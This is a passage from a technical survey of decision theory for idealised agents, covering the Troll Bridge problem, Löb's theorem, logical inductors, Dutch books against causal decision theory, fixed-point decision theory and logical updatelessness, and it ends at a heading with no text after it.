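An example shows what happens to the agent's doubts about itself. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.001 to a fault in its logic that would make it cross by the chicken rule. Once it has proved Q, its beliefs look like this:

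| Case | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses by the chicken rule | 0.001 | −10 |
| Crosses because crossing looks better | 0 | 10 |
| Stays | 0.999 | 0 |

The value of crossing is

E[U | cross] = (−10 × 0.001 + 10 × 0) / 0.001 = −10.

Dividing by the probability of crossing turns a one in a thousand chance of a fault into certainty. In the example with the two notes, the same division usefully removed the agent's guess about its own choice, but here it also removes the agent's confidence in its own logic. An agent that weighed the risk of a fault without this division would value crossing at 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98.

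### Why this is more than caution

The agent would refuse to cross even if the loss from an explosion were much smaller than 10, because the argument requires only that exploding be worse than staying. If the payoff for an explosion were −0.000001, the agent would value crossing at −0.000001, which is still less than 0, and would give up a possible 10 to avoid it. An agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure that its logic was faulty. *Pitfalls with Proofs* (2022) makes the same point with an agent that initially gives the explosion only a one in a million chance, a belief that no longer matters once the agent finds the proof.

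So the agent assigns the wrong value to crossing, and changing its attitude to risk would not correct this. If it crossed because it expected 10, it would get 10. The proof that it would not get 10 depends on the agent treating that proof as a reason to stay.

Demski compares this to a chess player who could force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the rest, so she should play something else. A commenter defended her, arguing that someone whose skill varies from day to day might sensibly treat a risky-looking move as a sign of a bad day. Demski agreed, but said the reasoning is circular if the move looks bad only because she expects to play badly after it, and she expects to play badly only because she has made a bad move. He thinks the probabilistic agent's reasoning is circular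 in this way, and is less sure about the proof-based agent's.

Both agents stay when neither action looks better, and a commenter noted that the argument for the proof-based agent fails if it crosses by default instead. Demski responds by changing the troll as well, so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default or because of a tie. The agent then no longer seems to control the consistency of arithmetic, but it still concludes, by a circular argument, that the bridge would blow up.

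### An agent that has crossed safely before

An agent that faces the bridge every day could learn from experience that it is safe, but not by exploring, because crossing at random is also a bad reason and makes the troll blow up the bridge. If the agent could prove that crossing yields −10, it would cross only by exploring or by the chicken rule. The troll punishes both, so crossing would yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can again prove that crossing yields −10.

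With an exploration rate of 0.05, an agent that habitually crosses gets 10 on 95% of days, −10 on the 2.5% when it explores crossing, and 0 on the remaining 2.5%, for an average of 9.25. LIEDT values crossing at about 9.5, so it has reason to keep crossing. LICDT counts only exploration days, when crossing always blows up the bridge, so it learns not to cross, without needing a proof.

*Troll Bridge* reports that LIEDT eventually refuses to cross too. It may cross profitably for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, before it finds the Löbian proof and stops. Its average payoff would then fall from 9.25 to −0.25. From then on it would cross only when exploring, so every crossing would end in an explosion and its experience would be consistent with the proof.

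The post doesn't derive this claim. The closest thing to a derivation is a sketch in Demski's earlier *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), for an agent that chooses using an earlier stage of a logical inductor. Suppose that by this stage the deductive process has output a proof that crossing on day n ends in an explosion. If n is large enough, the market's prices will reflect the proof, so the agent will cross only by exploring, which blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem then yields the proof for all sufficiently large n. Using an even earlier stage only postpones the failure, provided that the stage keeps advancing as n grows. Demski wrote that he had not checked the sketch in detail. Its weakest step is the assumption that the market's prices must reflect the proof before the agent acts.

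### Whether the agent is making a mistake

Some readers think the proof-based agent reasons well. As one put it, the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea, which amounts to proving its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. So if it crosses, the bridge blows up. Demski agrees this reasoning isn't obviously pathological. He thinks the crux is whether an agent can reasonably believe that it controls whether PA is consistent. Defenders of proof-based decision theory have told him that it can, and that the problem is therefore unfair. But this defence relies on the agent needing a proof before it acts. The probabilistic agent could cross without one, so its certainty that crossing would blow up the bridge is harder to defend.

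Another commenter distinguished between predicting the agent and being the agent. An observer who knows the agent's source code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. The agent's conditional expectation is right for that observer but wrong for choosing, because the agent's choice is supposed to depend on what would happen if it crossed. Demski agreed. This is an objection to the conditional rule itself, which gives the agent the observer's expectation.

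A second group of replies criticizes the problem as too contrived. Diffractor's *Musings on Exploration* argues that a troll can defeat almost any method of learning by trial. If an agent adds a bonus to actions that would teach it something, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus is large. A troll could do the same to humans by blowing up the bridge whenever a person thinks "I feel like doing something unusual". Learning what causes what depends on experiments, so Diffractor sees no reason to expect good results from an agent whose experiments are punished.

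This reply is convincing for exploring agents but not for the probabilistic agent with the chicken rule. That agent doesn't experiment, and as long as its logic is consistent, it never does what the troll would punish. Demski grants that solving Troll Bridge might be too much to demand of any theory, and he doesn't expect such cases to be common. He uses it to check whether a theory of counterfactuals is right, because simple, outlandish cases are easier to analyse than realistic ones. Casper gives a more practical reason to study contrived cases. An agent that does well in every ordinary situation may still have a weakness that an adversary could exploit.

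Reinforcement learners don't rely on proofs, but they can also fail to cross. If the troll punishes exploration and the learner starts with low expectations of the bridge, every exploratory crossing keeps those expectations low. A learner that starts with high expectations crosses at once and keeps crossing. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski uses this contrast to say what a real Troll Bridge problem requires. The agent must fail whatever its initial beliefs, and there must be some sense in which it could succeed by simply crossing. If the troll also punished any crossing not supported by a record of successful crossings, every learner would fail. But staying off the bridge would not be irrational, because no learner could make the first successful crossing.

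### Following proofs less closely

The argument against the probabilistic agent assumes that the agent's beliefs respect every proof, but real agents find only some proofs. Demski replied that the agent needs to respect only the proofs it finds, as long as it eventually finds the Löbian one. When a commenter doubted that Löb's theorem applies to a limited search, Demski pointed to Critch's bounded version, which he acknowledged needs further assumptions.

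Another commenter suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. Demski objected that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still unreliable. It would also have no way to correct itself if it wrongly judged a useful line of thought to be harmful.

A more promising approach is to let the agent's beliefs follow proofs only loosely. For example, Löb's theorem fails if we replace "provable" with "has a probability of at least 0.95". The theorem's proof requires that if X and "if X then Y" both meet the standard, Y does too. But if each has a probability of 0.95, the probability of Y could be as low as 0.90.

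Demski objects that loose beliefs are less accurate, because traders can profit from any gap between a proved sentence's price and $1. Closing the gap makes the market more accurate but also makes the agent refuse to cross the bridge. He knows of no principle of good reasoning that favours leaving the gap open in this one case.

### A market that can pass the bridge

Diffractor's *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) shows how an agent might cross using conditional expectations. Crossing safely pays 1, staying pays 0.5, and the troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of 0, when the agent crosses by exploring. Diffractor expects the agent to fail if the market raises a sentence's price to 1 as soon as a proof of it appears. The standard logical induction algorithm seems to allow this failure too. It limits what each trader can lose, but a bet on a proved sentence can't lose in any plausible world,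 so the limit doesn't restrict it. A small trader can wait for a proof and then buy as many shares as it can specify, outweighing all the other traders. A proof that crossing ends in an explosion would then set the price and keep the agent off the bridge, giving the link between proof and action that the argument from Löb's theorem needs.

The same loophole affects the five-and-ten problem. A dominant trader can't keep undervaluing the $10 note if a proof of its payoff lets a small trader outbid the dominant one. Diffractor concludes that this invalidates an earlier argument that different inductors can settle on different notes. But the loophole might also bring back spurious proofs, and Diffractor suspects that choosing the order in which proofs appear could make any inductor settle on either note.

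To close the loophole, Diffractor limits the number of shares a trader can buy or sell, even when the sentence has been proved. A trader with a budget of $100 that could already be down $40 may trade at most 60 shares. Diffractor then adds a wealthy trader called the enforcer. It starts buying when the price of a conditional share in a successful crossing falls below 51 cents, and is ready to spend its whole budget by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. As long as the enforcer can outbid the other traders, the agent values crossing at more than 0.505. The enforcer begins trading only once the market's estimate of the value of staying is within 0.005 of the true value, 0.5, so the agent values staying at no more than 0.505 and crosses.

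Even if someone proved that crossing ends in an explosion, the enforcer could keep the price up, and the agent would cross safely. The explosion no longer follows from its being provable, so the Löbian argument fails and the proof need never appear.

The enforcer must not run out of money. At an exploration rate of 0.05, one crossing in 39 ends in an explosion. The enforcer loses about 51 cents a share on that crossing and gains about 49 cents a share on each of the others, for an average gain of about 46 cents. By Diffractor's bound, the other traders together can sell at most seven shares at first, and this limit changes as they win or lose. If the enforcer starts with $100 and the others always sell as much as they can, they would need five explosions in a row to overtake it straight away, which has a chance of about one in 90 million.

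They might still catch up more slowly. Diffractor is confident that a gambler who plays a losing game against a much richer opponent will very probably never catch up, but did not prove the exact result needed. The argument also assumes that exploration is truly random and that news of explosions doesn't reach the market more readily than news of safe crossings. On these assumptions, a rich enough enforcer can bring the probability that the agent crosses on every later day, except when it explores, as close to 1 as one likes.

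The resulting market isn't technically a logical inductor, because it adjusts to proofs more slowly and an efficient trader could exploit it by placing rapidly growing bets on settled sentences. Diffractor argues that all the theorems in the original logical induction paper still hold for it. This weakens Demski's complaint that looseness makes beliefs worse, although traders can still make the extra profit. A more serious limitation is that the designer adds the enforcer because she already knows that the agent should cross. The enforcer works like the dominant trader that kept Garrabrant's agent away from the $10 note, except that its bets happen to be right. Diffractor calls the solution "horribly hacky" and expects the true solution not to need exploration.

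The result does show that not every agent with a market that learns from proofs must refuse to cross. Under the modified budgets, whether the agent crosses can depend on its initial traders, much as a reinforcement learner's choice depends on its starting beliefs.

### Why dropping the chicken rule does not help

All these trolls exploit the fact that the agent can cross without judging crossing to be the better action. Removing the chicken rule and exploration would prevent this, but the agent would then face 0/0 again or, if it acts on proofs, the spurious proofs that made it take the $5. Demski considers such proofs much more common than trolls.

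A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* thought that an agent might keep the chicken rule as a foundation for its reasoning but choose not to apply it in cases like Troll Bridge. Nobody in that discussion constructed such an agent. If the agent keeps the rule, the argument has to fail somewhere else. One candidate is step 2 of the probabilistic version, where a proof that crossing yields −10 forces the agent to value crossing at −10. Rejecting that step requires letting the agent assign an action a different value from the one it can prove, which an ordinary conditional expectation does not permit.

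## Whether counterfactual expectations must equal conditional ones

An agent could cross the troll's bridge if it valued crossing by some number other than its conditional expectation. Let C(a) be the agent's counterfactual expectation for action a, the number by which it values a. The causal rule calculates C(a) by holding fixed whatever the action does not cause, and a designer might use other rules. Under the conditional rule, C(a) is E[U | a], short for E[U | "A() = a"]. Demski has argued that an agent can be made to lose money for certain if its C(a) differs from its E[U | a], at least when it might really take action a.

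### A ticket bought and sold back

The agent again faces the $1 and $10 boxes, with a predictor that is always right. It thinks it 10% likely that it will take only the $10 box. Its conditional expectations are $10 for taking one box and $1 for taking both. But the agent chooses by the causal rule, which treats the $10 box as full with probability 0.1 whichever choice it makes. Its counterfactual expectations are therefore C(one box) = $1 and C(both) = $2.

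1. Before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it a ticket for 20 cents. If the agent takes one box, the ticket pays whatever is in the box minus $1, so the holder owes $1 if the box is empty. If the agent takes both boxes, the ticket is void. The agent expects $9 from the ticket if it takes one box, which makes the ticket worth 0.1 × 9 = 90 cents, so it buys.
2. As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers 10 cents to have the ticket back. The agent now has four options, and it values them by its counterfactual expectations:

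| | Keep the ticket | Sell the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 1 + (1 − 1) = $1.00 | $1.10 |
| Both boxes | $2.00 | $2.10 |

3. Selling looks 10 cents better whichever boxes the agent takes, so it sells. It has paid 20 cents, got 10 back, and holds nothing.

The bookmaker needs to know only the agent's two expectations for one action and the probability of that action, and the agent knows these too. The agent learns nothing between the two offers. It changes its mind about the ticket because it uses conditional expectations before the choice and counterfactual ones during it.

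The bookmaker can win at most P(a) × |C(a) − E[U | a]|, which is 90 cents here. If the agent were only 0.1% likely to take one box, the limit would be about 1 cent, and at probability 0 there would be no sure loss. An agent certain to take both boxes can therefore keep its causal beliefs, because taking both is worth $1 under either rule.

Demski's first version of the Dutch book argument, in *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), used Death in Damascus. Death has foreseen whether a man will stay in Damascus or run, and waits for him there. While choosing, the man thinks both predictions are equally likely, so he expects a 50% chance of survival whatever he does. He pays 1 for a bet that returns 3 if he lives. Once he has acted, he is sure he will die, so he accepts 0.5 in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if he lives. The two bets cancel, leaving him with a loss of 0.5 whether he lives or dies.

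*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) showed that a seller can exploit a buyer who follows the causal rule, even if her predictions are imperfect. She offers two boxes for $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Since he can buy at most one box, she must have filled at least one, so by his own probabilities one of them is at least 50% likely to be full. The causal rule values that box at $1.50 or more, so he buys it. But a box he buys holds $3 only 25% of the time, so he loses an average of 25 cents.

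To make the loss certain, the seller approaches him the day before and offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. He knows that he would buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. The seller needs to predict him only slightly better than chance if she adjusts the amount in the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a buyer might avoid the loss by randomising, and describe variants that penalise this. They add that anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, and this applies to A().

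*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) suggests a reason for such losses. It concerns the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes a person once or twice depending on a coin toss, erases her memory in between, and asks how likely heads is. "Halfers" answer one half and "thirders" one third. An earlier Dutch book worked against halfers who follow the causal rule, and the paper adds one against thirders who follow it. It attributes the losses to the causal rule letting outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence the decision. In the two-box example, finding $11 is such an outcome because the predictor is never wrong, so conditional expectations give it no weight.

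### Whether the bookmaker changes the choice

These arguments assume that the bets don't change the rest of the problem. Diffractor challenged this assumption with a choice between two paths. Going right lowers utility by 10, and being hit by a cosmic ray lowers it by 1,000. The agent almost always goes left, so if it does go right, the most likely reason is that a ray has scrambled its circuits. So C(right) is −10, but E[U | right] is about −1,010.

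Diffractor tried to exploit this gap with a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right without being hit by a ray. But with the bet, going right is worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, which beats going left. The agent now goes right on purpose, so going right is no longer evidence of a ray, and the gap closes.

Demski replied that the bookmaker should use smaller bets. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million. Before the choice, the bookmaker offers the agent a ticket that pays 2 if the agent goes right and a ray hits it. The ticket is worth about two millionths of a unit and sells for one millionth, so the agent buys it. As the agent chooses to go left, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for a tenth of a millionth. The agent accepts, because the ticket seems worthless now that it is going left. The agent has lost nine tenths of a millionth. Bets this small can't outweigh a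 difference of 10 between the paths. Demski later conceded that shrinking the bets is not completely convincing, because even a tiny bet could decide between two exactly tied actions.

Shrinking the bets also does not answer a second objection, that the agent may never choose the unlikely action. The agent chooses left, and a ray then makes it go right. An agent that distinguishes what it chooses from what it ends up doing would see that the ticket is still worth two millionths, and would refuse to sell it for a tenth of a millionth.

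Exploration raises the same difficulty. Suppose the agent with the two boxes usually takes both, and takes one box only when it explores, on 2.5% of days. C(one box) is then 25 cents, so the bookmaker's ticket pays $9.75 on those days and is worth about 24 cents. The agent buys it for 20 cents. On ordinary days, it sells a void ticket for 10 cents. If it has no choice on exploration days, it keeps the ticket and collects $9.75. Its average profit is then about 14 cents a day.

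Demski accepts that such an agent avoids the sure loss but says the causal rule still gives bad advice. If the rule must advise an agent on every action, including exploratory ones, it would advise selling the ticket every time. This defence works only if a decision theory should be judged by its advice to agents that do not follow it. Philosophers often judge theories this way, but a sure loss for an agent that follows the rule would be stronger evidence.

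The argument is strongest for decisions so finely balanced that a logical inductor can't foresee them. The agent then gives substantial probability to several actions, any of which it might choose. Even then, it might work out more about its choice between the two offers, and its counterfactual expectations might change enough for it to keep the ticket. Demski therefore claims only that C(a) should approach E[U | a] over a long series of decisions, for actions whose probability stays above some fixed level, because a logical inductor can lose only a limited amount to bookmakers.

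A Dutch book also doesn't show which of the two expectations is wrong. In the two-path example, an agent that deliberately went right would almost certainly lose 10, so −10 seems the better guide, and one commenter attributed the other figure to a fault in the agent's beliefs. Demski concludes from the argument only that the two expectations should agree, not that the evidential rule is better than every alternative.

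### What a joint distribution leaves open

Conditional expectations come from a joint distribution, a list of how probable each combination of facts is. Such a list doesn't say which facts to hold fixed when supposing that another had been different. Suppose a coin has landed tails, out of sight, and someone guesses heads. How would the coin have landed if she had guessed tails? Obviously it would still have landed tails. But consider a third fact, whether the guess and the coin differ, which logicians call their XOR. These four cases are equally likely:

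| Guess | Coin | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | No |
| Heads | Tails | Yes |
| Tails | Tails | No |
| Tails | Heads | Yes |

The second row is the actual case. Changing the guess while holding the coin fixed gives the third row. Holding the difference fixed instead gives the fourth, where the coin lands heads because she guessed tails. The probabilities can't rule this out, because the guess is independent of both the coin and the difference, and any two of the three facts determine the third.

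People reject the fourth row because they know that the coin landed before the guess and that the guess does not affect it. A logical inductor supplies a joint distribution over sentences but no such account of what depends on what. A rule of holding the simpler sentence fixed would give different answers depending on the terms one starts with. If "differ" were the basic term, the sentence about the coin's side would be the compound one.

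This doesn't matter when one chooses a guess in advance. If a correct guess earns $1, guessing tails is worth 50 cents whichever fact one holds fixed. More generally, if a fact is independent of the action and the two together determine the payoff, averaging the payoff over that fact gives exactly the conditional expectation given the action.

Counterfactual and conditional expectations differ when the fact held fixed is correlated with the action. In the two-box example, the content of the $10 box is correlated with the choice, but the accuracy of the prediction is not, because the prediction is always right. An agent that has taken one box and found $10 can conclude that taking both would have paid $11 if it holds the content fixed, or $1 if it holds the accuracy fixed. Only the $1 answer satisfies Demski's equality. In the coin example, however, two contradictory answers both satisfy it,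 so the equality limits what an agent may believe about untaken actions without determining it.

### Counterfactuals as separate beliefs

In 2021, Demski proposed a middle position in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. He holds that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, but that the agent should not calculate them from the conditional ones. Counterfactuals would be separate beliefs, constrained by a few axioms.

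The simplest version adds a new kind of sentence, C(Y | X), which means that Y would be so if X were. It has one firm axiom:

if C(Y | X) and X are both true, then Y is true.

The agent can therefore test its beliefs about an action's consequences by taking that action. It always takes the action with the best counterfactual expectation. It needs no chicken rule, because it can have a counterfactual expectation even for an action it has proved it won't take. It also has no forced exploration, and experiments only when the information seems worth it.

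Eisenstat favoured something like this for a time, and presented Troll Bridge as an argument for it. Demski thinks it is too permissive, because it would let an agent keep believing that taking both boxes is better, however much evidence it had that the predictor was accurate. Eisenstat also came to accept the Dutch book argument. Demski therefore wants extra axioms under which counterfactual and conditional expectations approach each other as the agent gains experience, without having to be equal at every moment.

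This freedom is what stops the proof that kept earlier agents off the bridge:

1. Suppose the agent can prove "if A() = cross then U() = −10".
2. Its conditional expectation for crossing is then −10.
3. Its counterfactual expectation can still be 10, because no axiom makes it follow the proof.
4. The agent therefore crosses because it expects to do well.
5. The troll punishes only crossing for a bad reason, so the bridge stands and the agent gets 10.

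The argument from Löb's theorem fails because step 5 does not end in an explosion, as the argument requires, so the proof never appears. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing can then also be 10. The two expectations differ only under the supposition in step 1. Because they are in fact equal, the bookmaker has nothing to exploit.

A troll might blow up the bridge whenever an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski answers that this troll would punish every agent that departs from the evidential rule, and agents that follow the rule don't cross anyway. Since no agent could cross safely, staying off the bridge would not be a mistake.

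A commenter proposed a more worrying troll, which targets the reasoning an agent uses to get its counterfactual expectations. If that reasoning is a formal system X, the troll can blow up the bridge when X is inconsistent, and the original argument still works inside X. Keeping X separate from the agent's ordinary logic doesn't help if X obeys similar rules. Demski replied that X should be very weak, since counterfactuals may violate logic. But he called the concern serious, because even a system without built-in logic might come to believe something like arithmetic strongly enough to fail in the same way.

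### What taking one box teaches

Counterfactual beliefs of this kind can also be hard to correct. Demski gives an example with the $1 and $10 boxes and a perfect predictor, in which the agent's beliefs come from a market with two kinds of traders. Let p be the market's probability that the agent takes one box. Physical traders hold the content of the box fixed, and logical traders hold the accuracy of the prediction fixed:

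| | Physical traders | Logical traders |
|---|---|---|
| C(one box) | 10p | 10 |
| C(both) | 10p + 1 | 1 |

Suppose the physical traders dominate. If the market assigns probability 1 to the agent taking both boxes, p is 0 and everyone values that action at $1. They disagree only about the action the agent does not take, so they learn nothing from the day's result.

A finely balanced decision looks more promising. Suppose the agent places enough extra value on experiments to make p equal to 0.5. The physical traders then value taking one box at $5 and taking both at $6. A logical trader buys a share in the payoff of taking one box for $5 and sells a share in the payoff of taking both for $6. The agent takes one box and finds $10.

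The first share rises to $10, because a counterfactual about an action the agent takes must match what happens. This earns the logical trader $5. But the physical traders now know that the $10 box was full, so they conclude that taking both would have paid $11. They dominate the market, so the second share rises to $11 and the logical trader loses $5 on it. Nobody ever sees what taking both would have paid that day, so nothing forces the price back down.

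If the agent takes both boxes instead, it gets $1. The logical trader gains $5 on the second share, but the first falls from $5 to $0 because the $10 box was empty. The trader breaks even again, although it was right about the payoff both times. This holds for any p. If p is accurate, trading only one of the shares doesn't help on average either, because each share's price then equals its expected later value.

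Demski conjectured that the logical trader would not profit, and asked others to check this. In a later discussion, a commenter suggested that the price of the untaken action might stay the same, which would let the logical trader profit. Demski said he would welcome that result, but saw no way to ensure it while physical traders set the price.

Eisenstat once defended the physical traders' beliefs by arguing that the agent might suspect the predictor of paying $10 only when the agent takes one box as an experiment, and not when it does so by habit. No experiment could refute this suspicion, because the agent would be experimenting every time it took one box. Demski grants that the agent could not learn the truth in such a world, but he doubts that this justifies a way of learning that never drops the suspicion in the ordinary problem.

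Refunds would change who profits. Suppose the two traders make conditional bets at the same prices:

| Logical trader's result | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting counterfactual shares | 5 − 5 = 0 | −5 + 5 = 0 |
| Refunded conditional bets | 5, other bet refunded | 5, other bet refunded |

Now the logical trader gains $5 every time, and the physical traders eventually lose their influence. Refunds keep the disputed guess about the untaken action from affecting the traders' accounts. But refunds also protected the dominant trader that kept Garrabrant's agent from taking the $10 note, so they help only if the agent sometimes takes each action.

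### Bets that ignore some proofs

Ordinary conditional bets would bring back the Troll Bridge problem because they are combinations of shares, and a proof that crossing yields −10 makes the share in "the agent crosses and gets 10" worthless.

Demski therefore suggests making the conditional bet a single contract that traders can't split. It pays $1 if the agent crosses and gets 10, and refunds its price if the agent stays. Suppose its price is 95 cents when the proof appears. A trader who sells it because of the proof gains only if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes. If the agent crosses safely, the trader loses 5 cents. The price would thus depend on what happens when the agent crosses, rather than on the proof alone.

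This breaks the ratio formula for conditional probability. If the agent is 50% likely to cross, the formula gives a probability of 0 / 0.5 = 0 for safety given crossing, but the contract costs 95 cents. Philosophers who treat conditional probability as basic usually keep the formula wherever the condition has a positive probability, so Demski considers his suggestion more radical than theirs.

A bookmaker could also exploit a gap of this size. She could sell the agent the contract for 95 cents, buy a share in "cross and get 10" for nothing, and sell 0.95 of a share in "cross" for 47.5 cents. Whether the agent stays, crosses safely or blows up, the other sums cancel and she keeps the 47.5 cents. The proposal is safe from her only if the proof never appears. Demski hopes the contract itself ensures this, because an agent guided by it would cross for a good reason and so block the proof.

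The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, since it learns nothing from a contract that is always refunded. But the agent could now cross either because of that rule or because the contract made crossing look better, and the troll punishes it only for crossing because of the rule. Whether the agent crosses might still depend on which traders started out rich. In a later comment, Demski admitted that the contract sounds like "a huge hack".

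Demski wrote that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out", and listed the axioms, the contract and a theory of what such agents learn as open questions. He, Garrabrant and Eisenstat thought someone might once have worked out a similar contract for logical inductors, but they could not quickly reconstruct it. Demski suspected that this earlier contract did respond to proofs.

One reader objected that a list of desirable properties does not explain how an agent should form counterfactual beliefs, and that giving it a fixed belief that crossing yields 10 would be no answer. Others asked whether anyone had attempted the mathematics. A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* reported having a fairly simple theory in which the agent crosses the bridge and the two expectations agree, but had not fully formalised it and had no account of how the agent would learn.

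### Choosing among beliefs that make themselves true

Demski's *FixDT* (2023), short for "fixed-point decision theory", describes another way to compare actions, which he credits mainly to Garrabrant and Eisenstat. It applies when an agent's beliefs affect what happens, as when a magic door opens only for people who expect it to.

The agent starts with a function f that describes how its beliefs affect the world. If it assigned probability x to an event, the event would happen with probability f(x). The agent may adopt only a belief that would then be accurate, which is a fixed point where f(x) = x. If there are several fixed points, it adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

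Actions can then be events that the agent's beliefs bring about. Let x be the probability that the agent gives to taking the $10 note, and suppose its arm responds according to

f(x) = ½ + ½ ∛(2x − 1).

The fixed points are 0, ½ and 1, with expected payoffs of $5, $7.50 and $10, so the agent becomes certain that it will take the $10 and does so. It never has to suppose that it takes an action it considers impossible. This rule uses the ordinary expected utility of a different self-confirming belief, whereas the conditional rule would divide by the probability of an untaken action.

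But the agent must know f, and if it learns f from experience, the earlier problem returns. Suppose an influential trader always pulls x halfway towards 0. With enough money, it can leave 0 as the market's only fixed point. The agent then takes the $5, as the trader forecast, and the trader loses nothing. Demski considers this nearly the same problem as the mispricing of untaken actions.

Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. With the function above, a belief of 0.9 makes the agent take the $10 about 96% of the time, so traders profit by pushing x up until it reaches 1. If the arm instead followed ½ + ½(2x − 1)³, a belief of 0.9 would make the agent take the $10 only about 76% of the time, and traders would profit by pushing x down to ½. Certainty of taking the $10 would still be a fixed point, but experience would lead the agent away from it.

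Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the post, worked out a case in which the agent watches two switches. It controls one, a fair coin sets the other, and it doesn't know which is which. If the response is like the first function, the agent can tell from past positions which switch follows its beliefs, and it learns to control that one. If the response is like the second, the agent has only one fixed point, so it has nothing to choose. Kosoy saw no great harm in limiting the agent to fixed points that attract nearby beliefs.

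Demski worries that these can be the bad ones. He imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank failures frighten depositors. Each week about 5% more banks fail than the network forecast, so honest forecasters keep raising their numbers and more banks keep failing. The network could deliberately forecast 10% too few failures, but viewers who noticed would add the 10% back.

An informal model from June 2026 draws on this line of work and treats an agent's beliefs, goals and actions as aspects of a single web held together by local consistency. Like Demski's proposals, it is not yet a worked-out theory.

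## How much logic the agent should know before it conditions

LIEDT acts on the market's latest prices, which already reflect its own habits, and this caused its problems with untaken actions and with predictors. The agent could instead use prices from an earlier stage, when it had worked out less about itself. "A() = 5" and "A() = 10" might then both still be plausible, and the agent could condition on a whole policy before finding out which part of it applies. But those earlier prices would also reflect less information about everything else.

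### A problem with a hidden bit

Garrabrant uses a variant of the two notes to show what an agent can lose by relying on its latest beliefs. A bit b is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The agent sees b and takes a note. If b = 1, it also receives $100 times the probability that a strong predictor gives to its taking the $5 if b = 0. The predictor can work out what the agent would do for either value of b, but it learns b itself only much later. These are the agent's four policies and what they earn:

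| Note if b = 0 | Note if b = 1 | Earnings if b = 0 | Earnings if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10.00 |
| $5 | $10 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| $5 | $5 | $5 | $105 | $55.00 |
| $10 | $5 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

An agent that updates on b always takes the $10. If b = 0, there is no bonus, so the $10 note is worth $5 more. If b = 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if b were 0. Its present choice can't change that, so the $10 is still worth $5 more. Although the agent makes the better choice each time, it earns $47.50 less on average than one that takes the $5 when b = 0 and the $10 when b = 1.

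Before it sees b, the agent would therefore pay up to $47.50 to bind itself to that better policy. Garrabrant considers this a bad sign for any decision theory, because an agent that follows the theory would prefer to replace the theory. He thinks such situations are common. For example, someone who has no secret may refuse to answer questions, even though refusing hurts her socially, so that her refusal reveals nothing when she does have one.

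An updateless agent chooses its policy by the probabilities it had before it saw b. Writing A(0) and A(1) for what its program returns in the two cases, it calculates

E[U | "A(0) = 5 and A(1) = 10"] = ½ × 5 + ½ × 110 = 57.50

and finds that no other policy does as well. A Bayesian agent can always do this, because its current beliefs come from a fixed prior that it can consult again.

### When the bit is a fact of arithmetic

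In Garrabrant's problem, the axioms of arithmetic don't settle b. Diffractor's *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* (2023) discusses a case in which the axioms do settle the fact in question, which is whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. If it is, a reliable predictor called Omega will ask the agent for $10. If the digit is odd, Omega will pay the agent $100, provided that the agent would have handed over the $10 in the even case. Suppose the digit is even, and Omega asks for the money.

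Before anyone calculates the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the agent has calculated that the digit is even, it assigns probability 0 to an odd digit, and paying costs it $10. To pay anyway, the agent must disregard what it has proved. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* calls this ability "logical updatelessness".

A logical inductor has no fixed prior for the agent to return to, and its early prices are unreliable. They may not yet reflect even the connection between the text of A() and what A() returns. An agent that used them might expect $2 from the best policy in the table and $50 from the worst.

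*A Failed Attempt* tries to supply the missing prior with a universal inductor, which spreads its probability over infinite strings of bits and favours those that short programs can produce. The agent would learn about arithmetic by conditioning this prior on theorems, so it could undo the conditioning. But a short program can print pi. Describing a string that differs from pi only at one typical position around the trillionth takes about 40 more bits, to specify the position. If each extra bit halves the probability, this string is about a trillion times less likely than pi. Given enough of pi, a universal inductor therefore already assigns high probability to the correct distant digits. The agent needs uncertainty about what computations return, but this prior gives it uncertainty about which axioms hold.

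### Averaging over a series of problems

Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) has the agent treat today's problem as one of a long series and follow the strategy with the best average payoff, without going back to earlier beliefs. Suppose Omega looks at a new digit of pi each day. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on an even digit. Always paying earns about $4,950 a day on average and always refusing earns nothing, so the agent pays even when it knows that today's digit is even.

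Each day, the agent calculates what every strategy on a finite list would have earned on average so far. It keeps its current strategy unless another is ahead by more than a small margin. The margin prevents it from switching back and forth forever. Demski proves that the agent's average ends up within this margin of the best strategy's if the averages converge and early mistakes don't affect them in the long run.

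The proof assumes that the agent can find out what the strategies it did not follow would have earned, which presupposes a solution to the five-and-ten problem. The result also depends on which series the agent uses. In a series of only the days with even digits, refusing does best, although Omega makes exactly the same request on each of those days. Choosing a series therefore amounts to choosing a prior. Demski suggests preferring broader series but does not expect anyone to find a universal one.

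### Choosing a policy from an early stage

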